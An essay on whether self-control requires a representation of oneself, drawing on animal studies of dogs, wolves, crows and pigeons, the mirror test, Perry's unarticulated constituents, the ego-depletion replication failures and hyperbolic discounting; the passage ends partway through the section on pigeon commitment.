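# Does self-control require a representation of oneself?

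## What self-control and self-representation mean here

Self-control means forgoing something immediately attractive for the sake of a larger or later good. Psychologists study it in children, pigeons, apes, crows and dogs, mostly by offering a choice between a small reward now and a better one later. Philosophers ask what an agent must be able to think in order to resist an impulse. Some hold that it must be able to think of itself, for instance by picturing itself doing the better thing. Others doubt this, because some animals, some patients with amnesia and some computer programs appear to wait or plan without any such thought.

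A dog that has been told to stay leaves a piece of sausage on the floor in front of it. A woman who wants a car turns down restaurant meals for two years and saves the money. Both hold back from something they could have at once. To represent something is to have an internal state that stands for it. What must the dog and the woman each represent in order to hold back?

The dog needs to register the sausage, the command, and perhaps what owners do when dogs hold a stay and when they break it. That list does not include the dog itself. The woman has to represent a car she does not own and a sum she has not reached. She may also think of herself driving the car, but she could just think "car, by next summer" without specifying the driver, since nobody else is going to get the car that her savings buy. Here X stands for the thought of a thing or an act alone (the car, staying put), and S(X)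 stands for the self-reflective thought of oneself having it or doing it. The dispute is over whether X is enough for self-control, and what S(X) adds when it is present.

### Self-control and inhibition

Researchers on animal behaviour have used "self-control" loosely, and Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, tried to define it more precisely. On his account, a self-control task has three features. First, the subject knows of at least two options and can get either one by responding differently. Second, both options are worth something to it, but it would prefer one if all else were equal. Third, the preferred option requires more of the subject, usually more time and sometimes more effort. Without the less demanding option, the subject would only have to suppress a response and would have no decision to make.

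Inhibition is the suppression of a ready response, whether or not a later reward is at stake. In the standard example, the cylinder task, an animal learns to reach round the side of an opaque tube to get food, and the experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal can now see the food and must avoid bumping straight into the wall in front of it. MacLean and colleagues gave this task and a similar one to 567 animals of 36 species and published the results as a study of the evolution of self-control. Beran objects that the animals in the cylinder task had no option of getting less food sooner, since each had one piece of food and one sensible way to reach it.

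The complaint seems right, and it applies to the dog. If the dog has learned only that it must not move after the word "stay", it is merely inhibiting a lunge. It is exercising self-control if it has learned that holding the stay brings something better than the sausage, though it would look the same to an onlooker in both cases.

Beran also counts some cases in which the agent does more rather than less, such as giving up the attractive option of going home to work late for extra pay. Waiting is not always wise, however. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) lists the risks for an animal that waits: it loses time for other things, the food may vanish, a rival may get there first, or a predator may attack. So an animal that takes the small reward may have judged its surroundings correctly.

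### The tests

In a delay choice test, the subject chooses once between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, often by pressing one of two keys. Experimenters look for the delay at which the subject values the two equally, which gives a measure of delay discounting, the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* (Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2017) reports that rats reach this point at a delay of several seconds, whereas chimpanzees have waited several minutes for a better reward.

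Delay maintenance tasks are harder to pass without self-control, because the smaller reward stays within reach throughout the wait. In an exchange task, the experimenter gives the animal a piece of food and swaps it for a better one if the animal still has it at the end of the wait. Some birds hold the food in their beaks while they wait. In an accumulation task, pieces of food arrive one by one within reach, and the supply stops as soon as the animal starts to eat. Miller and colleagues cite a carrion crow that waited ten minutes in an exchange for better food and a grey parrot that waited fifteen. However, the parrot had learned a "wait" command, which the experimenter gave during the test, so its case is closer to that of the dog told to stay than to that of the woman with the savings account. Other grey parrots waited only a few seconds.

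A subject can choose to wait and then fail to keep waiting. In a hybrid task that Beran describes, the subject first picks between two rewards and, if it picks the larger one, must then wait while the pieces pile up in front of it. Capuchin monkeys often picked the larger reward and then ate so early that they ended with less than the smaller option would have given them. Chimpanzees did better. The woman faces both problems. Opening the account is a delay choice, and leaving it alone in a bad month is delay maintenance, unless she has had the bank lock the money away. That would be commitment in advance, an early act that removes a later temptation from her options.

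These tests may not all measure one ability. Brucks and colleagues gave 67 dogs up to five tests, including a detour test that worked on the same principle as the cylinder, with sausage inside a clear plastic box open on one side. Another test stopped rewarding dogs for choosing a previously rewarded object, and a waiting test offered poor food now or good food later. Dogs' performance did not correlate across tests, but only 35 dogs finished all five and only 37 did the waiting test, so the study could have missed a modest link. Miller and colleagues also found no significant correlation between exchange and accumulation in crows and ravens, but with few birds and a p-value of .071, that result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no relation.

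Even so, anyone who says that self-control as such requires a self-representation has the burden of proof, because the claim could be true for some of these tests but not others.

### Grades of self-representation

A self-representation is any internal state that stands for the system that has it. Many kinds of state fit this definition, and much of the disagreement in this area comes from people having different ones in mind.

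A modest form of self-representation is a map of the body, which tracks where the limbs are. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, mentions Ian Waterman, who at nineteen lost his sense of touch and of limb position from the neck down. He was not paralysed, but he had to watch his limbs to know where they were. An animal without a body map would have trouble moving, though it is much less clear that it would also have trouble waiting.

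Agent-relative information guides a system from its own position (food ahead, danger near) without standing for the system, so strictly speaking it falls just outside self-representation. Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and shoots out its tongue whenever a piece of food is one metre away. To predict when the tongue will shoot out, an observer normally has to find out where the creature is and where the food is. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it could get from the time an echo takes to return. Seeing its own reflection would not help it catch food. Prosser calls the creature's representation of the distance "first-person redundant" because the creature has no use for a separate representation of itself.

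Next comes recognising oneself in a mirror, and then having the concept that English speakers express with "I". Having that concept takes more than having information about the person one happens to be. John Perry, the philosopher whose work started much of this debate, once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper who was spilling it that his bag was torn. He stopped only when he realised that he was that shopper, and until then he had been thinking about himself, but not as "I".

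A further step is to represent oneself as extended in time. An agent that does this takes the person who will exist next year to be itself, and it may be capable of episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event in one's own future, such as the first drive in the new car. The last step is an evaluative self-image, a view of oneself as good or bad, admirable or not, against which one can measure one's actions. The woman may leave the savings alone because she does not want to be the sort of person who raids them. It is hard to see what the dog's equivalent would be.

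### What the mark test shows

Mirror recognition has the best-known test of all these grades. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970 with four wild-born chimpanzees (*Simian Selves*, 2026), and the clinical child psychologist Amsterdam devised it independently (*Wild recognition*, 2025). The animal first gets time with a mirror. Most animals initially treat the reflection as a stranger, but some later use the mirror to inspect their own bodies. In one version, the experimenter then marks the animal's face under anaesthetic and returns the mirror after the animal wakes (*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, 2010). To pass, the animal must touch or examine the mark only when it is in front of the mirror, and must ignore sham marks (*A preliminary attempt to investigate mirror self-recognition in Octopus vulgaris*, 2022). The sham marks help rule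 out the possibility that the animal merely felt something on its skin.

An animal that passes the mirror test has connected its reflection with its own body. Gallup and others take this as a sign of self-awareness, but that inference is disputed. Even on a generous reading, passing the test concerns only the animal's body as it looks now. It does not show that the animal expects to exist tomorrow, still less that it has an opinion of itself.

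Failing the mirror test is even weaker evidence than passing it. Gorillas failed for years, except Koko, whom humans had reared. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) gives a proposed explanation: gorillas avoid looking one another in the face, so they do not look straight at their reflections, and Koko had never picked up this habit. The same paper reports that among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass. It would be odd to conclude that only the magpies that pass have a self.

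Human results also suggest that failing the mark test does not show the lack of a self-concept. About 65 per cent of infants pass by eighteen months and some people never do, according to *If a fish can pass the mark test* (2019). In rural Kenya, only two of 82 children passed or showed any interest in the mark, which *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (2021) links to culture or early exposure to mirrors. Nobody infers that the other 80 lacked a concept of themselves. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) notes that many species, including dogs, have clearly negative results, and we should be just as cautious about inferring that dogs lack a self-concept.

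### Perry's Z-land and a reply

In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry argued that information can be about something, and guide action that suits it, even if nothing in the thinker's mind represents it. In his example, as Prosser retells it, the people of Z-land spend their whole lives in one place, never think about any other, and have no use for the word "here". When they say or think "it is raining now", their thought is true if and only if it is raining in Z-land. Rain always falls somewhere, so the truth of the thought depends on the place, but no part of the thought represents the place. Perry calls the place an "unarticulated constituent".

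A Z-lander can respond correctly to the rain he sees without representing Z-land, because the rain falls in the same place where he is about to put up an umbrella. If he began to travel, or to hear weather reports from elsewhere, he would have to keep track of places.

Similarly, an agent's thoughts need not represent the agent. "Food near" is true if and only if the food is near the one who thinks it. The animal that sees the food is also the animal that will walk to it, so the thought does not need to specify who the food is near. A delay does not obviously change this. "Better food soon, if no movement" is about the dog and can keep the dog still, as long as there is no other dog the thought could be about.

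The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) uses an example to set out a dispute over whether action requires first-person thought. François is about to be shot. He believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if he ducks, he wants François not to be shot, and he ducks. His friend Anais has the same beliefs and desire, but she runs for help. The philosophers Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre explain the difference by saying that François also believes that he himself is François. The sceptics Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer that no extra belief is necessary, because "François ducks" is an action available to François and not to Anais. Torre replies that availability is not enough, because the agent must also grasp the action as one of its own. If Anais had a magical power to make François duck but did not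 know that she had it, she still would not use it.

Prosser supports a similar conclusion with a regress argument. Let R(S, o) be the thought that a subject S is related in a certain way to an object o, for example that o is to S's left. Let R({S}, o) be a thought with the same content in the short form that the creature on the line uses, expressed in words as "o is to the left".

1. Suppose Smith has only R₁(Smith, o). Then he knows no more than any bystander who wants to get Smith to reach for o, and like the bystander he would have to act on Smith first.
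2. To act on Smith he must represent some relation R₂ between himself and Smith. If he has this too only in the long form, R₂(Smith, Smith), he is a bystander again and needs a further relation, R₃.
3. The series ends only with a representation in the short form. So no action of the ordinary human kind is possible without one.

The regress looks sound, but it weakens Perry's view less than one might expect. Smith needs a perspective, but the short form doesn't require a separate representation of Smith. One could still insist that Smith is part of the content, since the thought is true only if o is to Smith's left. In the terms defined above, that makes it agent-relative information rather than self-representation.

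The François case does call for more than this, but there the danger is reported in a statement about someone called François, which leaves open whom it threatens. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Understanding 'I'* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises an objection based on a more common situation, in which a father sees his daughter in danger and just acts, without relying on a representation of himself. First-person thought seems to be useful when information doesn't come from anyone's point of view. The woman gets such information whenever her bank writes to "the account holder", but as far as anyone knows, the dog never does.

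### Three theses

There are three positions to test against the cases.

- The all-forms thesis: every exercise of self-control requires self-representation.
- The some-forms thesis: certain kinds of self-control require it, and others do not.
- The aid thesis: self-representation makes self-control easier or more reliable, but no kind requires it.

Each thesis depends on which grade of self-representation is meant. If a body map is enough, the all-forms thesis is close to trivial for animals, since nearly any animal that can lunge at food presumably has one. The thesis becomes interesting if it requires the concept of "I" or a higher grade, and one good counterexample would then refute it. This would be a system that meets Beran's three conditions and waits because of the later reward, but either has no self-representation of the required grade or has one that plays no part in the waiting.

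The thesis that some forms of self-control require self-representation is harder to refute, because its defender can always switch to a more demanding form. The defender therefore has to name the form beforehand, such as saving money for years without supervision or locking it away in advance. If a system without the relevant self-representation manages that form, that version of the thesis is false.

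Two findings would count against the aid thesis. One would be a form of self-control that systems without self-representation never achieve, however much training or outside help they get. The other would be evidence that self-representation makes no difference to self-control. To test whether it makes a difference, an experimenter has to compare S(X) with X, not with the absence of any representation. If people save more after picturing themselves in the car, the increase may come from picturing the car, whether or not they are in it.

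A creature that waits but fails the mirror test does not necessarily refute the all-forms thesis. One carrion crow held out for ten minutes, and *Through the looking glass* (2022) reports that carrion crows fail the test, even though they show the same markers of conscious perception as humans. The failure may be a false negative. Even if it is genuine, it concerns only one grade of self-representation, and the crow could still in principle have some sense of itself as lasting through time. A creature that waits and passes would not confirm the thesis either, since one animal could have both abilities without any connection between them. To test whether waiting depends on self-representation, one would have to remove or add the self-representation and see whether the waiting changes.

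## Dogs that hold a stay and wait for better food

In 2010 an experiment seemed to settle the case of the dog and the sausage. Miller, Pattison and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Control Without a “Self”?*, reported that dogs and humans control themselves by means of the same limited supply of energy, the sugar in their blood. Popular accounts concluded that self-control requires no sense of self. (The lead author is Holly Miller, then a psychologist at the University of Kentucky, and not the Miller of the crow and parrot studies.)

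The experiment built on research on people. In the 1990s the social psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that every act of self-control uses up part of a limited supply, so someone who has just resisted a temptation does worse at the next task requiring restraint. They called this ego depletion, and later work identified the supply with glucose. Miller's team wanted to know whether a dog that has just held a long stay also does worse at the next task, and whether sugar removes the effect.

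Pacific Standard's *Dogs Offer Clues to Self-Control* describes the first experiment, with 13 dogs that already knew how to sit and stay. The team paired the dogs by training history. One dog in each pair held a sit-stay for ten minutes while its owner repeated the command as needed, and the other waited in a cage. Every dog then got a Tug-a-Jug, a clear cylinder that normally releases treats through a hole when the dog handles it properly, but the half wiener inside was too big to fit through. According to Scientific American's *Dog Tired*, the dogs that had held the stay gave up in under a minute, while the caged dogs kept trying for more than two minutes.

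In the second experiment, 22 dogs went through the same two conditions, but before they got the toy, half the dogs in each condition drank glucose and half drank something sugar-free. With glucose, the dogs that had held the stay persisted as long as the ones that had only waited. With the sugar-free drink, the dogs that had held the stay gave up early again. Each of the four groups had only five or six dogs, which is very few for a claim about the biology of willpower.

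### Who said that self-control needs a self?

Scientific American contrasts these results with a view it attributes to scientists in general, that delaying gratification requires a personal identity because a person has to compare who they are now with who they want to be. The article doesn't name anyone who holds this view. As described, the view requires an evaluative self-image, the highest of the grades set out earlier, and it would be strange to claim that a child who waits for a second biscuit must have an ideal self in mind.

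Weaker versions of the claim are easier to find. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, suggests only that self-control "may also be associated with the development of self-awareness". The idea that the two abilities develop together would still hold if researchers found an animal with one and not the other.

Baumeister and his colleagues put the self at the centre of their theory in their 1998 paper, "Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?" But by the active self they meant whatever in a person makes choices and overrides impulses. A dog could have an active self in that sense without ever thinking about itself. So the depletion theory doesn't imply that self-control requires a representation of oneself, which is the view the dog experiments were supposed to refute.

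### From shared depletion to "no self needed"

Spelled out, the argument from the dog experiments runs as follows.

1. When people exert self-control, they do worse at a later task, and sugar removes the deficit.
2. Dogs show the same deficit and the same recovery.
3. So dogs and people control themselves by the same mechanism.
4. Dogs have no self, in whatever sense is relevant.
5. So the mechanism works without a self, and human self-control does not need one either.

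Even if the findings about people and dogs are both correct, they establish a shared mechanism only in a weak sense. Two processes can use the same energy source and do different things with it. The dog's restraint and the saver's could both depend on glucose while only the saver's involves a thought about herself, so the findings don't show that the saver could do without that thought.

The premise that dogs have no self is an assumption. Neither experiment tested what the dogs represented about themselves, and failing a mirror test is poor evidence that dogs lack any self-representation.

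If dogs lack a self and holding a stay is self-control, then a single obedient dog refutes the thesis that all forms of self-control require a self. The sugar drink isn't needed for that refutation. It matters only for the further claim that human self-control is the same kind of thing as the dog's. Scientific American makes that claim when it extends the result to going to the gym and saving for college. The argument is least convincing here, because no dog in the experiments did anything that resembles saving for college. Someone who thinks that only certain forms of self-control need a self could accept every result without changing their view.

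### What happened to depletion

The evidence for depletion in people looked strong in 2010. A meta-analysis that year pooled nearly 200 results and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which counts as medium-sized. But journals seldom publish failed experiments, and researchers had begun telling each other about theirs at conferences. In 2016 Martin Hagger, who had led the meta-analysis, coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, using a protocol registered in advance. The effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task, a computer exercise about words containing the letter e, had not made people override a habit. Vohs then led a replication in 36 laboratories, with about 3,500 participants and procedures that experts in the field had helped choose, and the effect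 was 0.06.

The glucose explanation is also poorly supported. Robert Kurzban argued that a few minutes of mental effort hardly change how much glucose the brain uses. Daniel Molden and colleagues found that people did better at self-control tasks after rinsing their mouths with a sugary solution without swallowing any, which suggests that the sugar affected their motivation. *Self-regulatory depletion in dogs* accepts that sugar may work without supplying energy and tests whether it works by releasing insulin. Fructose restored the dogs' persistence as glucose did, even though it does not release insulin. These results largely undermine the original claim that dogs and people share an energy resource.

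Miller's group also looked for depletion in dogs with other tasks. In *Too dog tired to avoid danger* (2012), Miller, DeWall and colleagues had dogs either sit still for ten minutes or wait in a cage, then let them into a room with a caged, snarling dog. Live Science's *In Self-Control, Dogs Are Only Human* reports that ten dogs took part and that a robotic toy hamster ran about during the stay. The dogs spent 58.9 per cent of their time in the part of the room nearest the snarling dog after the stay, compared with 41.8 per cent after waiting in the cage. Holly Miller interpreted this as rashness, but the dogs might simply have wanted to explore after sitting still for ten minutes and watching a hamster they weren't allowed to chase.

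The other extension is more damaging to the theory. In *The Effects of Initial Self-Control Exertion and Subsequent Glucose Consumption*, Miller (2013) tested eight dogs on a search task. An experimenter put food in one of two containers at the ends of a beam, rotated the beam 90 degrees, and drew a curtain for a delay adjusted to each dog. The dog then chose a container. Each dog did the task after holding a stay and after time in the cage, with glucose and with a sugar-free drink.

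Overall, the dogs searched less accurately after the stay, as the theory predicts. But glucose did not help, and if anything it made them worse. When Miller analyzed the two drinks separately, the stay made a significant difference only when the dogs had drunk glucose. There was no significant difference with the sugar-free drink (p > .60), where depletion should be clearest. This is weak evidence, because the interaction between drink and stay was not significant and a sample of eight dogs could easily hide a real effect, but a theory on which sugar cures depletion did not predict this pattern.

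Miller offered several explanations, any of which could be true. The search may have become so familiar that it took no effort, although the dogs were right only about three times in four. The dose was twice that of the 2010 study and may have dulled their appetite. Excitement may have released the dogs' own glucose, so that the drink raised their blood glucose too far. She also concluded that depletion can occur without a change in blood glucose, a view her critics could share.

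*Sharing More Than the Sofa* (Beurms and Miller, 2016) gives the best reason to take the dog studies seriously. In people, depletion depends partly on what they believe about willpower, and dogs presumably have no such beliefs. If dogs still show depletion after holding a stay, something biological must contribute to it. This is a fair point, and using dogs also removes the worry that participants behave as they think the experimenter wants. But the argument assumes the effect in dogs is real, and the evidence for that effect is a handful of small experiments from one group of researchers.

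Tests on other animals are scarce. *Self-control depletion in tufted capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)* mentions one in which honeybees preferred a smaller immediate reward after 24 hours without food, but not after 6 or 18. A starving bee has good reason to eat at once, so its choice need not show a loss of control.

If we reject depletion entirely, we also lose the claim that dogs and people use the same mechanism. But the dogs did sit still for ten minutes, with about three reminders on average, and whether that was self-control doesn't depend on glucose. If it was self-control without self-representation, then the thesis that all forms of self-control require self-representation is false.

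### Is a stay self-control or obedience?

Brucks, Soliani and colleagues (2017), in *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs’ success*, warn against inferring self-control from trained restraint. A dog that leaves food on the ground may be obeying, or it may be giving up the food to avoid conflict with its owner. They call this social inhibition.

The training in Miller's 2013 study shows how hard it is to tell whether a dog holding a stay is waiting for a better reward. Over three weeks, the experimenter rewarded the dogs for longer and longer stays. If a dog moved, she made a buzzing noise and repeated the command. If it completed the stay, she praised it and gave it a few small pieces of wiener. A dog that held still might have been waiting for the wiener. That would meet Beran's conditions, because the dog could get up now or stay for something better, and staying was harder.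 But it might equally have been avoiding the buzzer, or doing what it always did after that command. An experimenter could find out by varying the reward. If the dog stays longer for more wiener, the later reward is part of the reason it stays. In this experiment, however, every completed stay earned the same reward.

The unsolvable toy has a similar problem. Persistence at it was supposed to measure how much self-control the dog had left, but the dog had no smaller, sooner reward to turn down. The food also could not come out, so giving up after fifty seconds was arguably a better decision than persisting.

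Obedience can also take effort. *A human-like EEG signature of cognitive control in the domestic dog* uses electrical activity recorded from dogs' heads to suggest that dogs may rely on cognitive control, and not only conditioning, when they avoid what their owner has forbidden. If so, a dog under command is actively restraining an impulse, though this could still be inhibition rather than self-control.

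### Swapping a small piece for a larger one

Leonardi, Vick and Dufour (2011) tested fewer dogs in *Waiting for more* but got closer to an answer. They trained five pet dogs to drop an object into a container in return for food. In the first test, the experimenter gave a dog one kind of food and held up another to trade for it. The dogs readily gave up plain biscuit for sausage or a beef chew, but mostly refused the reverse trade. This suggests they weren't blindly obeying, because a dog that merely did what the situation seemed to demand would have given up the sausage too.

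Four of the dogs went on to the delay test (the fifth was pregnant). Each dog received a strip of chicken chew and saw a piece two, four or eight times as large in the experimenter's hand. A lid covered the container until the delay was over. If the dog still had its piece whole when the lid came off, it could swap it for the larger one. The experimenter kept silent, avoided eye contact and gave no sign of approval or disapproval.

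The longest delays after which the dogs completed a swap were 10 seconds for Bailey, 20 for Jet, 320 for Bonnie and 640 (10 minutes 40 seconds) for Ellie. The 18-minute waits that later papers often credit to dogs in this study come from a trial in which Ellie held out for 1,090 seconds but then ate the food. Bonnie ran in circles while she waited. Ellie sat still, often with her eyes closed, and sometimes put the food on the floor in front of her for up to a minute.

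When the dogs gave up is more informative than their records. As the delays grew, Bonnie and Ellie began to eat early in the trial, first when the reward was only twice as large, then when it was four times as large, and last when it was eight times as large. A dog that waited until its self-restraint happened to fail would be about equally likely to give up at any moment, so these two seem to have judged at the outset whether the reward was worth the wait. This pattern is delay discounting, and it is hard to explain if the dogs were just complying with a person who wanted them to wait.

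Leonardi and colleagues conclude that dogs anticipate how long a delay will last, and that the common belief that dogs live in the moment needs rethinking. The first conclusion seems right, but each dog faced the same delay for 48 trials before the delay increased, so it could learn from the preceding trials how long the lid would stay on. This requires some representation of time, but the dog doesn't have to imagine itself at a later moment, and the researchers say that their results are not direct evidence of planning.

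### Hiding the humans

In the exchange study, the dogs could see the experimenter holding the food, and two of the dogs were hers. Brucks and colleagues therefore tested sixteen dogs with the people hidden behind a curtain. Each dog had a bowl of poorer food within reach and could see a bowl of better food out of reach. If the dog left the first bowl alone for long enough, the second moved within reach. The dogs had had little training and did not have to hold anything in their mouths.

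Most of the dogs hardly waited. Half managed ten seconds at most when the later food was of a better kind, and half managed two seconds at most when it was just more of the same food. The longest wait for better food was 140 seconds. One dog waited more than fifteen minutes for a larger amount, but the researchers left him out of their later analyses as an outlier.

They compare an average of 83 seconds for a larger amount with 247 seconds in the earlier exchange study, and suggest that the dogs in that study treated the task as a social obligation. The dog that waited fifteen minutes accounts for most of the 83 seconds. Without him, the average falls to under half a minute and the gap between the studies widens. The exchange average is also a poor summary, because it combines two dogs that waited twenty seconds or less with two that waited for minutes. The studies differed in more than whether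 people were visible. The exchange dogs had much more training, and they moved up to the next delay after one success, whereas Brucks and colleagues required three.

Even with the curtain, some dogs waited for a minute or two with nobody in sight, and most of those that gave up did so early in the trial, as Bonnie and Ellie had. In the test with better food, dogs waited more often if they looked away from the food, lay down or kept their distance. Children who cover their eyes in front of a sweet also wait longer. Looking away makes the food less tempting, and a dog can do it without thinking of itself as tempted. It could have learned that food is easier to leave alone when it is out of sight, or it might look away for some other reason and benefit by accident.

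### Dogs and wolves

In *Dogs wait longer for better rewards than wolves*, Range, Brucks and Virányi (2020) tested five dogs and eight wolves raised in similar conditions at the Wolf Science Center in Austria. A familiar trainer sat behind a fence and pushed a piece of dry food within reach on a sliding panel while holding up sausage or meat. If the animal left the dry food alone until the end of the delay, it could push the panel back and get the better food.

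The dogs' longest waits averaged 66 seconds, and the wolves' averaged 24. One dog raised the dogs' average a good deal, since the published figures are consistent with four dogs reaching 45 seconds and one reaching 150. But all five dogs waited longer than any of the wolves.

| Study | Animals | Person in view | Typical longest wait | Best completed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardi and colleagues | 4 dogs | yes, holding the food | two at 20 s or less, two above 300 s | 640 s |
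| Brucks and colleagues, better food | pet dogs | no | half at 10 s or less | 140 s |
| Brucks and colleagues, more food | pet dogs | no | half at 2 s or less | about 920 s |
| Range and colleagues | 5 dogs | yes, a trainer | 45 s | 150 s |
| Range and colleagues | 8 wolves | yes, a trainer | about 24 s | 35 s |

Range and colleagues do not conclude that domestication gave dogs more self-control, because the dogs may have seen the task as an exercise in obedience. Dogs defer to people more than wolves do, and the person in front of them owned the food. The wolves were also more restless, moving about for half of the waiting time, compared with a sixth for the dogs.

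The paper also raises the possibility that the wolves understood the task better. Half the trials in every session had a delay of only two seconds. As the delays in the other trials grew, the dogs began to fail these easy trials too, while the wolves' performance in them held steady. An animal that waits when the delay is short and eats at once when it is long still does quite well, and it avoids the frustrating trials. If the wolves were doing this, their shorter waits reflect a sensible strategy rather than weak self-control.

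Training complicates all these comparisons. In the delay task of *Dogs Exhibiting High Levels of Aggressive Reactivity Show Impaired Self-Control Abilities*, more than half the dogs failed the training, and those that passed reached the maximum delay. Most of the sample were working dogs or highly trained. Yet training does not seem to improve dogs' self-control in general. In *Training Does Not Uniformly Increase Canine Self-Control*, Silver, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the clear tube described earlier, which tests inhibition, to compare pet dogs with dogs trained in agility, scent work and barn hunt, a sport in which dogs search for rats. They found no uniform advantage for the trained dogs.

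This fits with the lack of correlation, mentioned earlier, between dogs' scores on the curtain test and on tests of inhibition. Noise may explain some of this. In one of Brucks and colleagues' tests, dogs had to leave a box and press a buzzer to open it, and twelve never completed the test because they had not learned to press the buzzer or were afraid of the sound the box made. But Range and colleagues cite several other studies that found the same lack of correlation, including one on wolves.

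The result weakens the depletion argument, which depends on a stay, an impossible toy and a snarling terrier all drawing on one supply. A shared supply is still possible, since two skills can tire together without being equally strong in the same dogs, but there is less reason to believe in one. The result also means that the stay and the exchange have to count separately as evidence against the all-forms thesis. The exchange is better evidence because Bonnie and Ellie adjusted their waiting to the size of the reward, while the stay is doubtful because it may be obedience.

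To wait ten minutes, Ellie had to represent the piece she had, the larger piece in the hand, the closed lid, and roughly how long the lid stayed closed. A thought like "Bigger piece when the lid opens, if this one is still whole" would be enough. As with the dog told to stay, this is X without S(X). Ellie may also have thought about herself, but no measurement in the study could have detected that.

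### What dogs represent about themselves

Dogs fail the mark test, but the test uses a mirror, which suits animals that rely on sight, and dogs learn much more about each other by smell. In 2017 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz published a smell-based version. Dogs spent longer sniffing a canister of their own urine with an added scent than one of their own urine alone. In a second experiment they also spent longer on the altered urine than on the added scent alone, so the novelty of the scent doesn't fully explain their interest.

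Gallup and James Anderson objected that longer sniffing does not show that a dog recognizes the smell as its own. A dog knows the smell of its urine better than almost any other, and it could notice that something familiar had changed without connecting the smell to itself. People notice when their kitchen smells odd, and this doesn't require self-recognition. The scent test also has no equivalent to an animal touching the mark in the mark test.

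The third kind of evidence comes from testing whether dogs recognize their own body as an obstacle. In 2021 Rita Lenkei, Péter Pongrácz and colleagues in Budapest had dogs stand on a small mat while the owner asked for a toy. In the main condition the toy was attached to the mat, so the dog could not lift it while standing there. Dogs stepped off the mat sooner and more often than when the toy was attached to the ground, where stepping off would not have helped. The researchers concluded that dogs understand their own body can be in the way.

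However, dogs have experience with blankets and rugs, and may have learned that moving sometimes frees a stuck object. The test does not clearly distinguish that habit from an understanding of the body as an object with weight. It is still the most convincing of the three tests, perhaps because it requires the least. A dog that passes represents its body well enough to register what it is standing on.

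A body map of this sort probably helps a dog hold a stay. A dog can't hold a sit unless it can feel its haunches starting to leave the floor, and Ellie had to keep her jaw from closing on the chicken. If the all-forms thesis requires no more self-representation than that, dogs are not a counterexample to it. But the body map only helps a dog carry out the waiting. Ellie could not have used it to judge that a piece eight times as large was worth a ten-minute wait and a piece twice as large was not.

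## Pigeons that commit themselves in advance

Ellie could reach the chicken the whole time she waited. Pigeons are less patient than rats, monkeys or people, but some commit themselves in advance by pecking a key whose only effect is to keep a temptation from arriving. Doing this seems to require some self-knowledge. A woman who asks her bank to lock her savings away presumably expects that she would otherwise spend them. Does the pigeon have a similar expectation about itself?

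### Why preferences reverse

An animal has a reason to commit itself only if it prefers one thing from a distance and another up close. Whether it does depends on how a reward loses value with delay. On the hyperbolic formula, the present value of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. Suppose k is 1 per second. Two units of food now are worth 2, and four units after 4 seconds are worth 4/5, or 0.8, so the animal takes the two units. Now move both rewards 10 seconds further away. The smaller is worth 2/11 (0.18) and the larger 4/15 (0.27), so the animal prefers the larger. The switch comes when the added delay is 3 seconds, where each reward is worth 0.5.

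The exponential formula, V = Ae^(−cD), reduces value by the same percentage for every second of delay. If c is about 0.4 per second, the two rewards start with the same values as before, but the smaller one remains worth more however long the wait for both.

| Added delay | Hyperbolic: smaller | Hyperbolic: larger | Exponential: smaller | Exponential: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
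| 3 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 10 s | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The ratio of the two exponential values is ½e^(4c), which doesn't depend on the added delay. An exponential discounter can be patient or impatient, but its preference never changes as the rewards get closer, so it has no reason to commit itself in advance.

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested for the reversal directly. Six hungry pigeons chose between a green key, which gave 2 seconds of access to grain, and a white key, which gave 4 seconds of access but always 4 seconds later than the smaller reward. With almost no delay before the smaller reward, all six birds preferred it. As the delay before both rewards grew towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one before the delay reached 8 seconds.

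When the delay went back to almost nothing, four birds returned to the smaller reward, but two went on choosing the larger one every time. A fixed discount curve can't explain those two birds' choices. The experiment had run for 320 sessions over 11 months, and long exposure to delays can make pigeons more patient, so the birds' discount rate, k, may have changed.

### Pecking a temptation away

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, had already tested whether pigeons would act on the earlier preference. Their birds faced the same two rewards, 2 seconds of grain at once or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait, and always took the smaller. The experimenters then added a choice before this one. After a delay of T seconds, one option led to the choice between the two rewards, and the other led to the larger reward only.

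When T was short, the birds chose the path that kept both rewards available, and then took the smaller one. When T was long, the same birds chose the path with only the larger reward, even though they never resisted the small one when it was immediately available.

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974), a pigeon got a small amount of food at once if it pecked a key, and a larger amount later if it left the key alone. Some birds learned to peck another key beforehand, which prevented the tempting option from appearing. Ainslie writes in *Annotated Bibliography* that only a minority of the birds learned this, but those that did learned it robustly.

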